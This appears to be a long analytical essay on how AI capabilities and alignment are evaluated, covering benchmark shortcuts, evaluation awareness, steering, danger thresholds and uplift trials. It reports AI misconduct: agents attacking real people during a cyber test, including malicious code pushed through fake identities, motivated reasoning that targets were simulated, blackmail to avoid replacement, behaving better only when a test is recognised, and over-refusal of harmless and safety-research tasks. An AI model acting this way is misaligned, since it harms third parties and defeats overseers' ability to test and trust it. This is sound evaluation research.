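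*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a way to measure such effects in models that handle images as well as text. Testers compare a model's ordinary score with its scores when they supply correct or false answers to the earlier steps. If correct answers raise the score a lot, the earlier steps were part of the problem. The measurement can't show whether those steps belong to the ability being tested. Reading a grid from a picture is incidental to a test of abstract reasoning but part of a test of solving visual puzzles. The dispute over the scrambled alphabet was partly about whether counting letters is part of reasoning by analogy.

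A model's defender could blame every failure on some incidental demand of the test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) describes how psychologists comparing species guard against this by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the failure goes away. For example, chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the fairer test gave stronger evidence of a real difference between the species.

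Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Giving people the machine's limits helped explain why image-recognition networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the patterns that way, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone and a colleague, Zhou, asked people to choose among labels from that list, and the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

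Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone argues that neither human limits nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this difference, so those networks, now several generations old, probably lacked the ability. He also distinguishes processing information as people do from being intelligent, so a fair comparison can show a real difference in processing without showing that either system lacks intelligence.

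### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to define what having a capability means, which is what both sides are arguing about. They imagine a man called Kevin who reliably separates the genuine Ming vases in a set from the forgeries, but who might still lack the ability to detect forgeries. He may have seen all the vases before and remember their labels, or he may be picking out the vases in poor condition, which happen to be the fakes.

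On their account, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". It counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions. They suggest checking this by changing the prompt. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does.

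A model can correctly answer 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34 without adding the numbers. If the user has also told it to output 57 no matter what, it will still answer 57 after the user changes 23 to 24. If the user has instead told it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may happen to answer 57, but the answer might change when the user writes "plus" instead of "+".

Block's machine would pass this check, because it has a suitable reply to every variation. Harding and Sharadin accept that no behavioural test can separate two processes that always behave the same way, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. They also say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to call him able to detect forgeries. Block could agree, since he grants that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly and denies only that it thinks.

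They also allow for abilities that hold only in a particular setting. An auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has seen before can safely employ him, even though he would be useless in another saleroom.

### Three methods and three claims

Three cases make the arguments easier to compare. The first is a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100. The second is an adder that uses a general procedure no person would use. The third is the rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four. This rule is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100, because the modern calendar excludes century years not divisible by 400.

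| Method | Is it right across the range of use? | Does it work outside that range? | Do people do it this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of sums, used for numbers below 100 | Yes | No | Only for very small numbers |
| General but alien adder | Yes | Yes, as far as the procedure reaches | No |
| Divisible by four, used for 1901 to 2099 | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, often |

Someone who only needs correct answers within the range can accept all three methods. Someone who wants to know whether the system can add in general should accept only the alien adder, as Millière and Rathkopf would. A psychologist who wants a model of human thought would reject the adder and might be most interested in the leap-year rule. Whether a method is human and whether it is general are not reliable signs of each other, since the leap-year rule is a familiar human method that isn't general and the adder is general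 but not human.

The leap-year rule also shows why it can be hard to say whether a method is a shortcut. A company planning deliveries for the next ten years can use it without error. For a historian dating letters from 1900, the same rule is a shortcut that will eventually produce a mistake, because it fails for that year.

People who call a method general therefore need to say over what range. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a model has a capability if its average score over a stated range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. The verdict can therefore change with the range. The table scores 99% if 99% of the sums that users send involve two numbers below 100, but the same table scores 50% if only half do.

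Methods with the same average score can also fail in different places. An adder that makes random slips might also score 99%, but its mistakes would fall on sums of every size, while the table would get every larger sum wrong. The adder would be the better choice for a user with one large and important sum.

The range of test questions has to cover more than difficulty. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes on otherwise equivalent tasks when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. Somebody who had only tested people might not think to vary how likely the answer's text is.

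### What resemblance to people is good for

Mitchell, one of the ConceptARC researchers, is more interested in humanlike methods than Millière and Rathkopf are. She argues that we need to know how closely a system's understanding matches ours to predict how its abilities will carry over to the human world. She and her colleagues also think a system that has to explain itself to people needs humanlike abstractions.

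Her argument is most convincing for tasks where people set the standard. A few examples of a pattern always fit many rules, and the correct rule in a puzzle like those in ConceptARC is the one that people find natural. A sum, by contrast, has the same answer whoever works it out. Ordinary requests are like the puzzles. If somebody files three emails and asks an assistant to file the rest in the same way, the assistant has to find the rule that person had in mind, and a different rule that fits the three examples is no use, however general it is.

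An assistant that uses an alien method might still file the emails as the person would, and one could argue that this is all it needs to do. But testers can check only some of the cases. If a system uses the same concepts as people, testers have a reason to expect it to file the rest as the person would. With an alien method, they would need evidence from a wider range of cases to be equally confident.

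The benefit for explanations depends on whether they are true, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by the schoolbook method was false. An accurate explanation of an unfamiliar method would be harder to follow, but a reader could use it to work out where the method might fail.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He argues that critics examine a model's shortcuts closely but rarely apply the same scepticism to the human performance they compare it with. Someone who rejects a model's method because it fails on unusual cases should check whether people's methods fail on them too.

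### Why tests for people can be short

A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a few manoeuvres and whatever traffic the candidate meets. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate would recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, or understand that a child may follow a ball into the road. Almost everyone who can drive well enough to pass can also do these things, so the test can leave them out.

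Millière and Rathkopf point out that inferences from psychological tests rest on many assumptions about how people work, and that there is no reason to take these for granted in a language model. Mitchell's essay makes the same point about medical licensing exams and other tests that developers borrow from people. Such a test may be valid for people but misleading for a model. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) also questions whether benchmarks meant for humans are the right ones for models.

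A short test supports two inferences, and only one depends on what people are like. Suppose an exam board picks 200 questions at random from a pool of 10,000. A candidate who gets 180 right would probably get about 90% of the whole pool right, give or take four percentage points. This works as well for a model as for a person, as long as the answers to the chosen questions haven't leaked. But the board also assumes that a candidate who passes has many skills that no question in the pool covers. That assumption comes from long experience of people, and neither choosing the questions at random nor adding more from the same pool does anything to support it.

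Machines have often had one skill but lacked another that people would expect to go with it. Firestone mentions a question-answering system that beat champion quiz players but placed Toronto in the United States, and systems that solved college-level mathematics but could fail to add up a row of seven ones. These systems are old, and current models would have no trouble with either question. But newer models showed similar gaps in the PotARCin tests, where they could solve a puzzle and then fail another task that used the same rule.

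Animal researchers have had a similar problem. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports on a review of 40 years of comparative psychology studies. The reviewers criticise the assumption that mental skills cluster in animals as they do in humans.

Skills may well cluster in models in their own way. The rankings that Desai and colleagues collected suggest that a model that does well on one benchmark often does well on others. But those rankings cover only skills that already had a benchmark, and the skills that designers of human exams take for granted are the least likely to have one. Testers who give a model a human exam would need to work out for themselves what those skills are and test them separately, because the exam's designers had no reason to write down what every candidate could already do.

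## Safety tests passed for reasons the designers did not intend

A driving examiner can see how well a candidate drives, but learns less about how that person will drive alone, because nearly everyone is careful with an examiner in the car. Tests of a model's alignment have the same difficulty. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have set for it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts alignment tests with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. An alignment test has to determine whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

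A model that solves a hard problem by a sound method has shown that it can solve such problems at least sometimes, but a model that passes a safety test has shown only that it did no harm that time. Failing a safety test is more informative, because one harmful act shows that the model will sometimes do harm. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its rate of misbehaviour in similar runs is probably below 1%, because a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The calculation doesn't cover situations unlike those in the test, which may include situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

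### Refusals and surface wording

Some models pass safety tests by reacting to particular words. If a test contains only harmful requests, refusing is always right, so a model that refuses whenever it sees the word "kill" may look cautious. Harmless questions with the same vocabulary work as a control, because such a model will refuse those too. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, includes 250 of these harmless questions, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them.

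A refusal can also hide the behaviour that testers want to observe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed instances of sabotage in tests of four models on safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A model can't sabotage work it has refused, so the runs it refused don't show whether it would sabotage work it accepted.

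### The incident of July 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence about disposition came from a capability test that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

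Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

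AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also went beyond its instructions in some runs where it had everything it needed. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 believed the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise, since it had referred to them as "personas".

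### Telling the model that the target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the agent continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 notes stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Some stated that the attack was out of scope and would have consequences for real people.

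The researchers let the model continue its task from each edited summary while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

With about four notes, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 notes, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

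The notes changed what the model said about the maintainer but not what it did, so a mistaken belief of the kind it expressed when asked was probably not the main cause of the attack. Only 9% of these runs included reasoning that the tool results might be simulated, which is evidence against the objection that Mythos 5 recognized that the internet was simulated and knew nobody would be hurt.

Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human developers also keep. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went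 on. Yet another model judged that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs and supported a connection with the test in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", by which they mean that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task.

They also added a section to the summary repeating that the targets were real and telling the model not to attack them. With this section, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, compared with 25 of 25 without it. The model therefore responded much more to a direct prohibition than to facts that should have led it to the same decision. A safety test that included the prohibition would have recorded mostly passes. Those passes would be good evidence that the model usually obeys an explicit order, but not that it avoids harming strangers when nobody has thought to forbid it.

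Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack after the same summaries that led them to say, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the other three.

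### A hundred simulated scenarios

The replay began in the middle of one unusual attack, so the researchers also built 100 new scenarios with the help of a language model. In each, an agent had already failed several times at a hacking exercise and could choose to attack somebody outside it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

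| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
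| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but a tester should not draw the same conclusion about them. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, and it might have attacked an easier target, or attacked if it had been more skilled. OpenAI's later models did attack, and GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, as one would expect if a lack of skill had been keeping the rate down. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because many runs contained more than one.

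Lack of skill may also help explain why Opus 4.8 attacked in only 8% of these runs and Mythos 5 in 60%, even though Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5's behaviour had rated it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. The two models could have similar dispositions and still differ this much if Opus 4.8 more often failed to find a way to attack. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with more room. Alternatively, Anthropic's tests may have missed a real difference that only appears in long, difficult tasks.

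GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked in these scenarios, but all three often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident. Preparations counted as attacking in the replay, which accounts for some of the difference. The replay also put each model in the middle of an attack that its summary described as the model's own work, and a model that rarely starts an attack may still be likely to continue one.

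### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that somebody is testing it. In an early measurement in 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people in the study scored 0.92. Models could also often tell what a test was meant to measure.

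More recent figures for how often models recognise a test depend heavily on the method used. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Its reasoning may have left out suspicions it already had. But the question also gave it a reason to look for a hidden purpose, so it may have acted on such a suspicion in fewer than 45% of runs. Newer Claude models recognised the alignment test much more often by both measures. But awareness doesn't always increase from one model to the next. Souly and colleagues found that the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

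Recognising an alignment test and believing that the surroundings are simulated can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates how often it would misbehave in real use, whereas a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may be more willing to attack them, so the test overestimates that rate. In 89% of the scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each other model. Astra's attack rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replay for the same reason.

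Models sometimes mistake real surroundings for a simulation. In 0.76% of a model's real work inside the company, OpenAI found statements that the setting was simulated. The rate is low, but real tasks greatly outnumber tests. Suppose a model makes such statements in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, and one task in 1,000 is a test. In a million tasks, it would make about 240 of these statements in tests and 7,600 in real work, so about 97% of them would be wrong. The AISI team therefore advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

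### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that say they are in a test tend to behave better. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This correlation has at least two explanations. The model may have held back because it recognised the test, or it may have decided what to do for other reasons and then described the situation in a way that suited the decision, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with the maintainer.

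To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the situation the same. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They edited the model's written reasoning so that it did or did not treat the task as a test of alignment, then let the model continue. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not.

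That experiment changed only the model's written recognition that it was being tested. AISI's July study of cheating had shown that written reasoning often leaves out what matters, and Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can use a probe to look for recognition in the model's internal numbers. To get causal evidence, they use steering, which means finding the direction in those numbers that separates test prompts from ordinary ones and shifting the model along it while it works.

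In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues checked whether steering can reliably make a model behave in a test as it would in real use. They trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its computer code when it believed it was in a test and to leave the label out in real use. This harmless habit showed them which situation the model was acting on. When they steered the model away from recognising tests, it wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. They knew how the model would behave in real use because they had trained the habit into it. Researchers who steer an ordinary model don't know this, and they can't be sure that steering has removed all of the model's recognition of tests or that it has changed nothing else.

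Anthropic used a similar technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some tests. At least some of its good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on recognising that they were tests.

### Why newer models attacked less

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked in AISI's scenarios, but they also recognised the alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Their restraint could be the result of better training or of recognising the test. If they held back because they recognised the test, they might attack more often in real use. Training may also have made the models more careful in general, and so both less likely to attack and more likely to suspect that the opportunity was a test. In that case, recognition would go together with good behaviour without causing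 it.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it.

Suppose that Mythos 5.1 differed from Mythos 5 only in recognising tests, and that it never attacked when it recognised one. To bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs (1 − 0.3/60), including runs in which it didn't mention doing so. If it recognised the test in only 80% of runs, the rate would fall to 12%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement. Something besides recognition therefore probably improved, unless nearly all of the recognition that mattered went unmentioned. Steering Mythos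 5.1 away from recognition and rerunning the scenarios would test this more directly.

Anthropic published its own study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI. The study found that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and it calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organisations therefore agree about how serious the behaviour was, even though Anthropic made the model. Anthropic can better explain what changed in training, which AISI could not examine in detail, but it also has more reason to credit the training.

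### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine evidence like this into overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It also claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report bases the claim about misalignment partly on alignment test results, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

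*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

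Those two judgements are compatible. A method that would report low risk whether or not the risk was low provides little evidence, but there can be other reasons to believe the risk is low. Here the reason is that the models' abilities are limited, which resembles the reason GPT-5.5 did not attack in AISI's scenarios. This reason becomes weaker each time a developer releases a more capable model, and it depends on capability tests that don't underestimate the model.

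Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples that appear only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

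### Comparing tests with real use

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. The July incident allows a rough comparison between simulated and real behaviour. On the live internet, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 21% of its runs (9 of 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (1 of 35). In the simulated scenarios, they tried to deliver malicious code in 60% and 7% of runs, respectively. The rates aren't directly comparable because the starting conditions and definitions differ, but Mythos 5 had the higher rate in both settings. This is encouraging for simulated tests, although AISI designed the scenarios after the incident and knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

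Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. If a model can't tell such a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour can't result from recognising the test. Evaluators would still have to measure how well the model can tell the two apart, preferably using evidence from its internals as well as its own statements.

Studying logs from real use avoids the difficulty of imitating it in a test. In its March 2026 review of an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted weeks of public use without major incidents as evidence about the model. After four other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

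The search found the known cases again, which shows that it can detect similar incidents, but a reviewing model may miss others. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic had already concluded that its routine monitoring would probably have missed one of the four cases, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look justified.

AISI's agents had open internet access, no misuse filters and a hacking task that they could not easily solve. Few members of the public put a model in that position, so a long period of public use without incidents would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaves under those conditions.

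## Danger thresholds: test scores, trials with people and the cost of error

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model before there is any evidence from public use. Developers' frameworks guide this choice by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but most of the evidence on whether a model has reached them comes from tests, which measure something narrower than the thresholds describe.

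### How companies word their thresholds

The thresholds usually describe a real-world outcome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches another threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

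OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Under the April 2025 version, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

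None of these definitions specifies a method, so a model that helped a novice by a procedure no biologist would have thought of would still reach the threshold. The dispute over whether an alien method counts as the real ability therefore matters less here than it does for claims about reasoning. Shortcuts still matter, because a model that passes a biology exam only by picking the longest option can't help a novice build anything.

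Developers can't measure these outcomes directly without risking the harm they want to prevent, so they use tests as stand-ins. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They want each company to state how much risk it will accept, choose measurable indicators of that risk, and explain why each indicator level calls for a particular level of protection. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". The reviewers graded only what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

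Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong overall argument for safety. This avoids tying a decision to one flawed test, but it also means outsiders can't know beforehand what result would count as passing a threshold.

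### Shortcuts in a test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option biology questions, which experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help a weapons maker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to check whether a safeguard had kept small models ignorant of hazardous biology. The safeguard was to filter material on that subject out of the text used to train the models from scratch. A filtered model that scored above chance might have picked up some of the knowledge anyway, or might be using cues in the answer options.

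To look for such cues, the researchers gave three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, they would all have been right on about 14% of the questions (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), so they were probably responding to many of the same features of the options.

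Some of those features may involve real knowledge. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does in a flu virus. The correct option is both the longest and the only accurate description. A model could choose it based on its length or on some knowledge of virology.

The researchers then compared scores on the 405 shortcut questions with scores on the other 868.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
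|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Trained on filtered text (the weaker of two filters) | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered model scored 16 points above chance on the whole test but only 9 points above on the remaining questions. An evaluator who saw only the overall score would have overestimated how much hazardous biology the model knew. Part of the difference may have another cause, since questions that three models can answer from the options alone are probably easier than the rest.

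The team also tried a format that hides the options. The model reads only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In the later conference version, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the filtered models scored at about chance in this format. That fits the view that much of their apparent knowledge came from the multiple-choice format, although a model can also have learned a fact and still give a low probability to the exact wording of the answer.

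### What eight developers' biology tests could show

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI compared the public information on eight developers' biological-risk tests. They found no sign that four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released any. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

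Ho and Berg thought the benchmarks varied widely in quality. Many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, models have to find errors that the designers planted in published laboratory procedures, but a real wrongdoer could look up the correct version. They thought more of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By mid-2025, models had overtaken human experts on most of the public benchmarks, including this one.

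People who doubt that language models make biological attacks more likely usually argue that an attack also takes hands-on skill and access to equipment, and written tests cover neither well. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. They still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the same tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

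In their view, a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. The claim about high scores is well supported. But a low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have scored highly, and O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. Their filtered models had little hazardous knowledge, but could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A model like this would score low on a closed-book exam, but might still give useful help to someone who connected it to the internet.

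### Trials with people

A more direct way to estimate the danger is to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Researchers divide volunteers into groups, give the model to only some of the groups, and compare the results. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

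Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such trials should become routine. They note that earlier trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked some control groups or used methods that nobody could compare. They propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

Ho and Berg point out that the threshold Anthropic set for this ratio may have been impossible to reach. People without the model scored 25% in the trial, and Anthropic set the level of significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the ratio could not exceed four. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether they were capped at 100%.

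A ratio also doesn't show how many more people succeed. Suppose a model raises the success rate on one task from 0.1% to 0.5% and on another from 40% to 80%. The first is a fivefold uplift and the second only twofold. But if 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add four successes on the first and 400 on the second. For catastrophic harms, even four more successes could be unacceptable, so evaluators need both the ratio and the absolute increase.

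Trials with small groups can easily miss a large effect. If a model raised each person's chance of success from 1% to 5%, there would still be about a 60% chance that nobody in a group of ten using it would succeed (0.95¹⁰). Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. For a rise from 1% to 5%, that would take roughly 470 people in each group. Anthropic's trial could use fewer people because it graded written plans on a scale, but a good plan is further from the outcome in the threshold than finished laboratory work is. Vaccaro and colleagues add that finding no significant difference does not show that the model is safe. To support that claim, researchers have to show that any effect is smaller than a limit they chose in advance.

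A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. OpenAI's biology threshold measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2021. If the comparison group uses today's internet, a trial could underestimate that uplift, because the group may have better tools than people had in 2021. If both groups did well, the trial would show little uplift even though the task had become dangerously easy for everyone.

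Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer. This matters more as agents improve, because a novice who asks poor questions could hold back a model that would have succeeded without help.

Trials in a real laboratory would address the doubts about hands-on skill better than written plans can. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had funded longer studies of how practical skills affect the risk. Ho and Berg expect even these to leave room for argument. A laboratory trial could overestimate uplift if the harmless task is too easy or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could underestimate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt or the volunteers are less determined than an attacker.

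### How a dangerous model can fail

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tests of biological risk together follow a path to harm. If each task matches one step, evaluators can use the results to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. This is a clear improvement on unrelated quiz questions, because it forces evaluators to explain how a score connects to an outcome. ABC-Bench has three tasks, which agents complete mostly by writing code, and the paper acknowledges that they don't cover every step.

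This approach can underestimate a model's chance of success, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a path has four steps, and a model succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time and at the fourth 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the path is about 15% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Now suppose the model can get past the fourth step 70% of the time by a method no expert uses. Its real chance is then about 51%, but the test still gives 15%.

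Adding tests for more of the known steps doesn't reveal routes that nobody thought to test. A bank that tested whether thieves could pick its locks, disable its alarm and open its safe would not learn whether a thief could persuade the manager to open it. People choose the steps in such a test from what they have done or can imagine doing, but the easiest route for a model may not be the easiest for a person. If the grader in CVE-Bench had checked only for the intended attack, it would have recorded GPT-4o's server crash as a failure.

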